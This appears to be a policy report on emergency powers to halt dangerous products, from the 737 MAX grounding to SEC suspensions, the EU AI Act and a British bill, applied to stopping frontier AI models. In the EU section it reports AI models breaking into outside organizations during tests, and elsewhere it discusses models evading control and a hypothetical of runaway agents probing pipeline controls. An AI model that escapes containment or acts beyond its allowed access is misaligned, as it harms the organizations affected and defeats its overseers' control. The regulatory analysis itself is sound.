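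Under the mining title of the U.S. Code, a mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" decides on the spot how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to clear that area of all but certain exempt people. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and its causes have gone. The operator has 30 days to ask a review commission to change or cancel the order, but neither the commission nor a court can suspend it in the meantime. Miners' representatives can also apply, for example to have an order reinstated if they think the government lifted it too early.

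The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days to protect investors and the public interest. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on suspensions lists doubtful company information and possible market manipulation as typical reasons. The SEC gives no warning that it is considering a suspension, partly to protect companies it investigates but decides not to suspend.

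A stock listed on an exchange can trade again as soon as the suspension ends. For a stock sold through dealers, a broker must check the company's information and file a form with the industry's own regulator before price quotes resume. The SEC acknowledges that a suspension often causes the price to fall dramatically, so the damage can last much longer than ten days.

### Agencies that go to court first

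Other workplace inspectors have much less power than mine inspectors. *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a section of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement can remove them. An inspector who finds such a danger must warn the workers and the employer and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Only a judge can order the work to stop. The judge can do so without first notifying the employer, but such an order lasts at most five days.

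Workers can sue the Secretary for arbitrarily failing to ask for an order. In July 2020 a group sued the Secretary over COVID-19 precautions at a Maid-Rite plant. The district court dismissed the complaint and the group's supporters appealed, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. This process is slow for an infection that spreads in days, because workers must first sue to try to make the government file its own lawsuit.

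The Consumer Product Safety Commission also has to sue. It can ask a district court to seize a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury, or to order a recall, repair, replacement or refund. Federal consumer safety law doesn't require the Commission to compare the cost of such an order with its benefits before suing. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't address cost either.

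### A short order backed by a lawsuit

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act applies when pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The EPA must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. It can ask a federal court to stop the polluter. If a suit can't protect people promptly, the EPA can issue an order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

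The original 1970 version, reproduced in George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*, let the EPA sue only if state and local authorities had failed to act. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress let the EPA issue emergency orders in 1977, but they lapsed after 24 hours unless the EPA sued. In 1990 Congress extended the limit to 60 days. The earlier orders may have been too short to be useful, because one day is very little time to prepare a serious case about air pollution.

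| Power | Trigger | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | Administrator's opinion that an air safety emergency requires immediate action | None | Federal appeals court |
| FAA emergency action on a certificate | Air safety requires immediate effect | None | NTSB: 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the appeal |
| NRC immediately effective order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | None | Presiding officer within the NRC; order stays in force meanwhile |
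| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger | Until the danger and its causes have gone | Review commission, then courts; no temporary relief |
| SEC trading suspension | Public interest and protection of investors | 10 business days | Federal appeals court |
| Workplace imminent danger order | Death or serious harm likely before ordinary enforcement can work | 5 days if issued without notice; otherwise the judge decides | Judge decides before work stops |
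| Action against a hazardous consumer product | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | The judge decides | Judge decides before any recall or seizure |
| Clean Air Act order | Imminent and substantial endangerment, and a suit would be too slow | 60 days; at least 14 more if the EPA sues | Court can extend the order once the EPA sues |

### Approval before use

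The FAA and the NRC also decide who may operate in the first place. An airliner needs an approved design and its own airworthiness certificate, and a nuclear reactor needs a licence. These approvals make an emergency order easier to carry out, because the agency already knows who has the dangerous equipment and can keep it out of service until the owner has repaired it.

Makers of children's products can sell them without a government licence, but if a safety rule covers a product, the maker must first send samples to an accredited outside laboratory and certify that the product complies. The July FRONTIER Act's IVOs would play a similar role to these laboratories for very large AI developers, but would not hold up a release.

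The laboratory has an easier task because it tests a crib or a coat of paint against a published rule, whereas an IVO would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress introduced the laboratory tests in stages. In 2008 it gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission 30 days to publish accreditation requirements for lead paint testing, 60 days for cribs and pacifiers, and 90 days for small parts. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the risks that testers know how to measure, before an IVO can assess everything.

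### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash. The European Union, Britain and Australia acted within 48 hours of the crash, while the FAA at first found "no basis" for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). It was unusual for other countries to act before the FAA, because they had relied for decades on its judgment about which planes were safe (Fortune, 2019). More than 40 countries had banned the plane before the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737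 Max jets*.

The FAA changed its mind on March 13. Investigators had found evidence in the wreckage of how the plane was set up just after takeoff, and this, together with new and better satellite data about its path, showed similarities with the Lion Air crash. The FAA acted before it could prove what had gone wrong. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only "the possibility of a shared cause".

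Planes already in the air could land but not take off again. Airlines could get permits for flights without passengers, such as trips to a repair base. The order had no end date, and an airline that ignored it could lose its certificate.

*Last to ground the Max a Year Ago, FAA's global status shaken* (Levin, Ryan and Philip, 2020) says that the FAA waited for data and was the last regulator to act. That three-day wait caused no deaths, because no other MAX crashed during it. The FAA's earlier inaction did far more harm. It left the plane in service for the four and a half months between the two crashes, although it had its emergency power throughout and no casualty threshold to meet.

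One likely reason is that the FAA didn't know enough about the plane it had approved. It had delegated part of the certification work to a Boeing unit. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later examined the approval, including Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight control software that contributed to both crashes. The inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand those assessments until after the first crash.

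The watchdog also found that the delegation system didn't ensure that Boeing's certification staff were independent enough. The FAA and Boeing had nonetheless followed the established process. The FAA accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing.

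The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA replaced it, for existing US planes, with a directive that required repairs before a plane could fly again. Airlines also had to train their pilots and complete maintenance work, as the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* explained. Foreign regulators no longer relied on the FAA's judgment and withheld their own approval while they checked its work, according to Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX*.

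### Thirty-seven trading suspensions in a row

The SEC made the opposite mistake in the 1970s. In November 1973 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company that had allegedly issued misleading press releases, and it repeatedly renewed the ten-day order until January 1975. Three months later, after Canadian police began investigating possible manipulation of the stock, it started a second series of 37 consecutive orders that suspended trading for just over a year.

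Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares and had traded many more, challenged the suspensions. The SEC had offered him a hearing but never held one. He argued his own case before the Supreme Court and won.

In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could suspend trading for only ten days over any single set of circumstances, however often it reconsidered the need for a suspension. The Court called even one suspension without a hearing "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact". The SEC had given three reasons for the second series of suspensions. The Court doubted that these were separate reasons, and added that even if they were, 34 of the orders would still have no new basis.

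The majority thought ten days gave the SEC time to prepare other measures, such as a court injunction or a hearing on the stock's registration. The SEC complained that those measures weren't always available, but it had sought an injunction in this case.

The July FRONTIER Act would rule out the same abuse of its provisional orders. But *Sloan* interpreted one statute and didn't stop Congress from authorizing longer orders, and the bill's renewable final orders could lawfully keep a model off the market for years.

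The effects of a short-term order can also outlast it. The SEC recently suspended trading in more than a dozen foreign companies' stocks over alleged manipulation through social media, and months-long trading halts followed, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*.

### What an AI regulator would lack

AI officials have no standard of failure as clear as a plane crash, which investigators can also compare with other crashes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, described the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Two competent testers could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous, which would leave a judge little basis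 for deciding whether an official had acted carefully or out of fear.

The FAA also had records of two crashes to compare. Bommasani and his co-authors recommend gathering similar evidence about AI through adverse event reporting, which collects harms that occur once a model is in use. They expect the reports to show where existing agencies can act and where those agencies need new powers. They don't think governments should wait for disasters, though, and want policy to draw on predictions and simulations as well as observed harm. This is sensible for catastrophes, since waiting for two similar ones before acting would allow too much harm.

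Products that keep changing are also hard to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues warned in a 2023 white paper that improvements made after release can change how dangerous a model is, and recommended repeating the risk assessment when important new information appears. Aviation has struggled with this too, though Boeing redesigns planes far less often than developers can update models. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA guidance didn't adequately cover new technology added to an existing aircraft model, as MCAS was to the 737.

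An AI official would also observe the danger less directly than a mine inspector, who can walk into the tunnel. Under the July bill, the official would depend largely on reports from developers and IVOs. The resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would reduce that dependence.

The MAX case is a warning to a regulator that relies on private experts. IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's certification staff, but developers would still choose and pay them. Bommasani and his co-authors drew a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, and favor using the industry's expertise with strong ways to verify its safety claims independently. If officials can't understand an IVO's report, they may approve a safeguard without understanding it, as the FAA did with MCAS.

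How stopping an AI model compares with grounding planes or recalling products depends most on who holds copies of the model. If it runs only on its developer's computers, stopping it is easier than grounding a fleet, because one company can cut off every customer at once. An open-weight model is much harder to stop than a plane, and none of these agencies has a power that would deal with it well. A court can order a toy maker to recall a toy, and officials can seize the unsold stock, but someone who has downloaded a model can ignore a recall and make another copy in minutes. An order could still stop the developer from releasing the next version.

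### What an AI law could borrow

Adding a five-day review like the NTSB's would improve the July FRONTIER Act. In the earlier example, the fictional developer Eastmark could not sue until day 47. With a pilot's right of review, it would petition within two days of the order and have a ruling within another five, while the model stayed off. The reviewer would decide only whether there was an emergency and could leave the harder technical questions for later. It would need technical staff who didn't work for the Secretary, and Congress would have to create a reviewing body or expand an existing one.

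A compromise between the July bill and Anthropic's court-first draft could follow the Clean Air Act. The Secretary could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse unless the government sued within a fixed time. The Act's 60-day limit is too long for a product whose customers can leave in a week, but the 24-hour limit that Congress abandoned would push officials into court before they understood the incident. About seven to ten days seems more reasonable for AI, though no agency has tested a limit of that length.

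Stopping a dangerous activity safely can take planning. The MAX order let planes in flight land, and the workplace safety law lets some people stay behind to shut down a continuous process. An AI order could give a hospital a few hours to move to another model while cutting off everyone else immediately. The FAA can also restrict an activity without stopping it. In 2025 the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Order establishing operating limitations on the use of navigable airspace* required airlines to cut their daily schedules at certain airports. An AI regulator could likewise make a company run fewer agents instead of shutting down the model.

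The FAA's worst failure was that it did not act between the crashes, yet most of the debate about AI orders concerns officials who act too readily. The workplace safety law includes a right to sue over inaction. An AI law could similarly let people facing a specific danger ask a court to make the Secretary consider an order. The Maid-Rite case suggests that such a suit would be slow, and outsiders may not know about a danger inside an AI company. The right might therefore work best for evaluators or employees who had already reported a risk.

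The mining law has a separate procedure for dangers that aren't yet imminent. It applies if existing technology can't fix the conditions and there is no reasonable assurance that continued mining won't lead to imminent danger. The inspector issues a notice, the government investigates, and anyone with an interest can request a public hearing. The government can then close the affected area until it finds the conditions no longer exist.

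This would suit a model that showed signs of evading control but hadn't yet put anyone in immediate danger. Under the July bill, the Secretary would have to treat that model as an "imminent catastrophic risk" or leave it alone. A slower procedure would let the developer and outside experts examine the evidence before the model had to stop, and would reduce the temptation to stretch the word "imminent". It would also let the regulator be open about how long the closure might last. Boeing's engineers could repair the MAX, but a developer may not know how to make a model stop evading control, in which case nobody could say when an order would end.

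## Powers to stop a model in the European Union and Britain

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled under the EU's 2024 AI Act. The US bills only propose this power. British ministers have no such power over frontier models, which a House of Commons committee listed as a gap in November. The government has been seeking narrower powers to inspect and test.

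### Which models the EU law covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual US figure. Both of Northlight's fictional models would qualify, including the smaller one, which the July FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act did not cover.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the class, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

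Developers in this class must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for those reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Unlike the US bills, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and it also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to CSIS. The Commission would therefore not have to argue, as the Secretary of Commerce might, that thousands of small thefts made up a "single incident", but companies have less warning of what would justify a recall.

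### From a request for documents to a recall

Articles 91 to 93 set out the Commission's powers over these models, from least to most severe. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out most of this work.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office can first hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

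Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents weren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts, and the Commission can require access to the model's source code or to the model through a software interface.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to:

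- comply with certain duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The condition about an evaluation applies only to the second item in Article 93's list. For a recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so read literally, it lets the Commission recall a model it has never tested. But EU courts also require measures to be proportionate. A judge would probably ask why a milder step wouldn't have worked, and an evaluation would help the Commission answer.

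The company can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion, while Northlight, which earns about $60 million a year, could lose at least a quarter of its annual revenue. The Commission cannot shut off a model itself, so it depends on the fine and on the company's wish to keep European customers.

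### Whether the Commission can act at once

The Act has no separate emergency order, but it allows an authority to act quickly. It gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety checks, including at least 10 working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. The authority can skip this step if health, safety or another public interest protected by the law makes the matter too urgent to wait. It must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

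So the Commission can lawfully act before hearing from the company and hear from it afterwards, much as the Secretary of Commerce could under the July bill. The Act sets no expiry date for such a measure, whereas the Secretary's provisional order would lapse within 45 days. The company could go straight to the EU's General Court, but filing a case would not automatically suspend the measure. The company would have to ask the judges to suspend it while they considered the case.

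The scope of the Commission's powers matters more than how quickly it can use them. Its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns the model's availability on the European market and does not clearly cover training or internal use, which the July bill names. A request to reduce a systemic risk might apply to activity inside the company, but it would first require an evaluation.

### The first four months of enforcement

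By December 2026 the Commission had used only the first of these powers. On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the scientific panel that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't escape.

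OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Models from both companies had broken into outside organizations during tests that summer, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

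Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations based in the EU.

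The AI Office went 124 days from the start of its enforcement powers without a formal proceeding, nearly three times the length of the July bill's provisional order. The comparison is a little unfair, because the breaches had ended and nobody needed an emergency measure. But the EU also waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). An office that gets access this late will struggle to judge a model quickly in a crisis.

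### The research exemption

The planned cases may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption covers both companies' incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

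The text offers some support to each side. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, a duty that would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company's systems is certainly operating outside the laboratory.

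But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic meant to run a simulation and connected it to the internet by mistake. A company could reasonably argue that accidentally connecting a simulation to the internet doesn't make it real-world testing.

The timing of the release could settle some cases. If the model was already on sale when the company tested it, the company's claim to the exemption looks weak because the test didn't come before release. If the model was unreleased, the exemption's wording favours the companies but its purpose favours the Commission, and EU judges give weight to both.

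If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not use Europe's power to stop a model until the model was sold, so the power would have the same gap as a licence that applies only to public release.

### The ten gaps in Britain

Britain has an expert body but no frontier AI law for it to enforce. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, often before release. Companies give AISI access voluntarily. It has no legal right to that access, so the government has had to negotiate to keep it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said that the government had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI (Narayan, 2026).

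The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, drew the same conclusion. This committee of MPs can make recommendations but cannot make law. It found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definitions of unacceptable harm or of how much risk is tolerable;
2. no legal power to get access to models;
3. no independent check on companies' safety claims;
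4. too little control over training, containment and internal use;
5. no evidence of safety before release;
6. no duty to report incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee calls the seventh item the "power to stop". The power would be of little use if the government filled only that gap, because an official who can't see the model and never hears about incidents has no grounds for an order. The eighth item covers models that an order can't recall. The committee warns that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which makes the models hard to control.

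The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will share a new model, disclose an incident or act when its safety assessment differs from the government's. The simplest argument for a power to stop a model is that, at present, if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. The committee wants the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

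AISI could take on this job, but a separate regulator would have advantages. The committee attributes AISI's success to companies' cooperation and AISI's ability to attract talent, and wants to protect both. Engineers who now talk freely to AISI's testers might consult a lawyer first if those testers could halt their product. A separate regulator could act on AISI's findings and take the blame for the order. But AISI would have to hand over to the regulator in the middle of an emergency, and the people with the authority would know less about the model than the people who tested it.

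### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government chose a narrower route through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords had called in September for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch". Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

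He was more specific in his statement to Parliament on October 12, saying the government was considering how the bill could get companies to report near misses, reduce AI risks that spread across organizations, and help investigators understand what went wrong. The government tabled an amendment on October 19.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. Smith does not list a power to stop a model, and a month later the committee still considered that power missing.

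A different set of late amendments to the bill may come closer to giving ministers the power to stop a model. They would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026). If that power covered AI developers, a minister could keep a model out of power stations without stopping its use elsewhere.

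The main safeguard on the AI clause is procedural. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so affected companies could comment on the detailed rules. But Parliament usually can't amend secondary legislation, only accept or reject it, so the most important limits belong in the clause itself.

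On October 24 the clause was still a proposed amendment, and Smith expected the following Monday to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. If it becomes law, companies will still have to wait for the secondary legislation to learn exactly what they must do.

### The objection to its reach

Smith mainly objects that the clause would cover AI companies anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. The same could happen to a developer whose open-weight model someone else had built on, even if the developer had never dealt with a British customer.

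She also fears that companies will respond by keeping their models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own, and its security teams need the newest models to find software flaws before attackers do.

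Britain reached 7 percent without any frontier AI law, so something else must explain the delays there. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide than either figure alone to how much delay stricter rules might cause, though it could also have other causes.

It is also hard to avoid regulating foreign companies. The committee notes that US and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, so a law that applied only to British companies would miss nearly all of them. The EU's Act likewise covers foreign developers that sell in Europe. Smith's argument about open-weight models is stronger. A developer that publishes a model for free can't know who will install it, and has no contract with those users through which to help. To deal with this, Parliament could limit the duties to developers that knowingly supply an essential service, and place the rest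 on the company that chose the model.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since gone further in his statements. On November 30 he gave MPs four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and use for good. Human control includes being able to tell when a model is going wrong and to intervene, and independent verification could put outside experts inside AI companies. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain leads the G20. He also said that some people in the industry, worried by the pace, had told him intervention was needed.

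### Who decides, and how fast

The European Commission, which also writes policy and proposes laws, decides whether to stop a model in the European Union. In Britain, ministers would decide. Both arrangements are closer to the July FRONTIER Act's reliance on a cabinet secretary than to California's proposed commission or the judge in Anthropic's draft.

| Text | Who decides | What must happen first | What can stop |
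|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | At least 10 working days for the company to respond, unless the matter is urgent | Availability on the EU market |
| British AI clause (proposed amendment) | Government | Secondary legislation, then inspection or testing | Nothing, on Smith's description |
| July FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Notice and a chance to respond, unless there is no time | Training, release or internal use |
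| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Federal judge | A petition and a ruling | Release or use |

Suppose Eastmark's runaway agents were exploring the controls of three gas pipelines in Europe, and Eastmark reported the breach on day 5, the last day the EU code allows. If the Commission proposed a restriction the same day, it could act on day 19 after giving Eastmark the ordinary 10 working days to respond, or on day 5 if it treated the matter as urgent. The model was stopped on day 3 under the July bill and on day 12 by the judge under Anthropic's draft.

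Even then, the restriction might not stop the agents, because Eastmark could comply by cutting off its European customers while the agents kept running on its computers in California. British ministers could ask Eastmark to shut the model down, and the new clause might let them demand a test. The EU and Britain would probably need Eastmark's cooperation or the US government's help to stop the agents.

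## How the regulator is appointed, staffed and funded

An emergency order could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so it matters who can issue one, who can dismiss that person, and whether the office has the staff to judge the evidence. The withdrawn California initiative would have given this power to a commission whose members were protected from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would give it to officials inside the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made a commission like the one proposed in California very hard to create at the federal level.

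### Seven commissioners and four appointing authorities

Under Oldham's initiative, the governor would have named three of the seven commissioners, the attorney general two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly one each. The governor's choices would have needed Senate confirmation after public hearings. Nobody could have named a majority, so a governor who wanted a particular decision would have had to persuade at least one commissioner someone else had chosen.

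Commissioners would have served staggered six-year terms and could have been reappointed once. They could have been removed only for neglect, malfeasance, incapacity or "bias favoring regulated entities", after written notice and a chance to respond. Bias against the companies wasn't a ground for removal. The measure also didn't specify who could remove a commissioner, so the first attempt would probably have led to a lawsuit.

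Each of the seven commissioners would have needed expertise in at least one of six fields, from AI safety to corporate governance. All seven could therefore have been lawyers and economists who had never trained a model. A technical committee would have advised them, but they would not have had to follow its advice.

The measure excluded anyone who:

- worked or consulted for a frontier company;
- held more than $250,000 in one, apart from diversified funds;
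- had an immediate family member who was an executive, director or major owner of one;
- had held a senior job at one in the past three years, or had earned more than $100,000 from frontier companies in any of those years.

Someone who had left a frontier company earlier could serve, but had to sell any holdings above $50,000 and stay out of that company's cases for two years. A commissioner with a holding below $50,000 also had to stay out of that company's cases. A holding of $150,000 was below the level that disqualified its owner but above the limit of the recusal rule, and no clause clearly covered it. It is unclear whether its owner could have served, or could have voted on the company without restriction.

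For five years after leaving office, a commissioner could not work for a frontier company, accept more than $10,000 a year from one, or represent one before the commission. A senior researcher who left a company, waited three years, served one term and then waited out the five years would spend 14 years away from the industry. The rule would have stopped commissioners from pleasing a future employer, but few people at the height of a technical career would have accepted it. The most likely candidates would have been academics, officials and people close to retirement.

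### An office created by a definition

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Senate-confirmed Secretary of Commerce issues emergency orders. The Under Secretary for AI Security holds the bill's other main powers, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions, which provides only that the Secretary shall appoint someone to it. The bill doesn't require Senate confirmation, although the department's other under secretaries need it. It authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts.

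The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, but the bill sets none for the Under Secretary. General federal ethics law would apply instead. It bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest and restricts their lobbying after they leave, but it usually lets them take a job at a company they used to regulate.

These gaps probably come from redrafting. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, gave most of the same duties to a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary. It authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, gave wider power to charge fees, and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. It also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The drafters dropped the money and the hiring power when they replaced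 CAISI with the new office.

Congress could easily restore these provisions. Without them, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules while still looking for staff.

Appointment by the Secretary alone is faster, because Senate confirmation could take up most of those 180 days. But Congress could keep the Senate's check on someone with so much power over the industry by starting the 180 days when the Under Secretary takes office.

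### CAISI's place in the newer proposals

All three newer federal proposals would put their regulator in the Commerce Department. But Hashim and colleagues describe a substantial role for CAISI only under the SAFE AI Act draft, which would give CAISI the power to limit automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act depend less on CAISI's skill because they leave testing to IVOs.

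Hashim and colleagues don't describe how any of the three would appoint the regulator's head or pay for the office. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also didn't give those details when it announced the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Don Beyer said at the time that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The budget matters most for this draft, because the government would have to employ the evaluators it placed inside companies.

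A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unlike an office within the Department of Commerce, a separate department would not have to compete for its Secretary's attention, but the president could still dismiss its head.

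CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has come under closer White House supervision. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on November 8 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Congress could write a different chain of command into law, but it can no longer do much to protect the people in charge from dismissal.

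### When a president can dismiss a regulator

The US Constitution sets out how to appoint federal officers but has no provision for dismissing them, except by impeachment. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. Congress relied on this decision for decades when it created independent commissions.

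The Court then narrowed the rule. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down similar protection for the single director of a financial regulator, and a year later it did the same for the head of a housing finance agency, as Ballotpedia recounts. A Congress that wanted an independent AI regulator after 2020 would therefore have had to make it a commission.

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed that option too. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and she sued because he hadn't relied on any of the three grounds in the statute. A district court applied *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) and ordered the government to reinstate her, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

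The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Article II gives "the executive power" to the president alone, so officers who use part of that power must answer to him. In the majority's view, they do so only if he can dismiss them at will. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. The Court treated all of these as executive functions, so Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the commissioners.

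Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that nothing in the Constitution specifically addresses removal, that early writers disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow, because the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

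The Federal Reserve exception is hard to reconcile with a theory that puts all executive power in one person. A new AI regulator couldn't use the exception anyway, because it would have no historical tradition to rely on.

### What remains of an independent federal commission

Under *Slaughter*, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A commission that licensed verifiers or halted models would therefore exercise executive power. Congress could still give seven commissioners six-year terms, but a president could probably dismiss all seven on the first day in office.

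The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence. Congress could require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present for any decision (a quorum), or more than a simple majority of votes. If the president's party held four of seven seats and an order needed five votes, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. This would make it harder to use an order against a political enemy.

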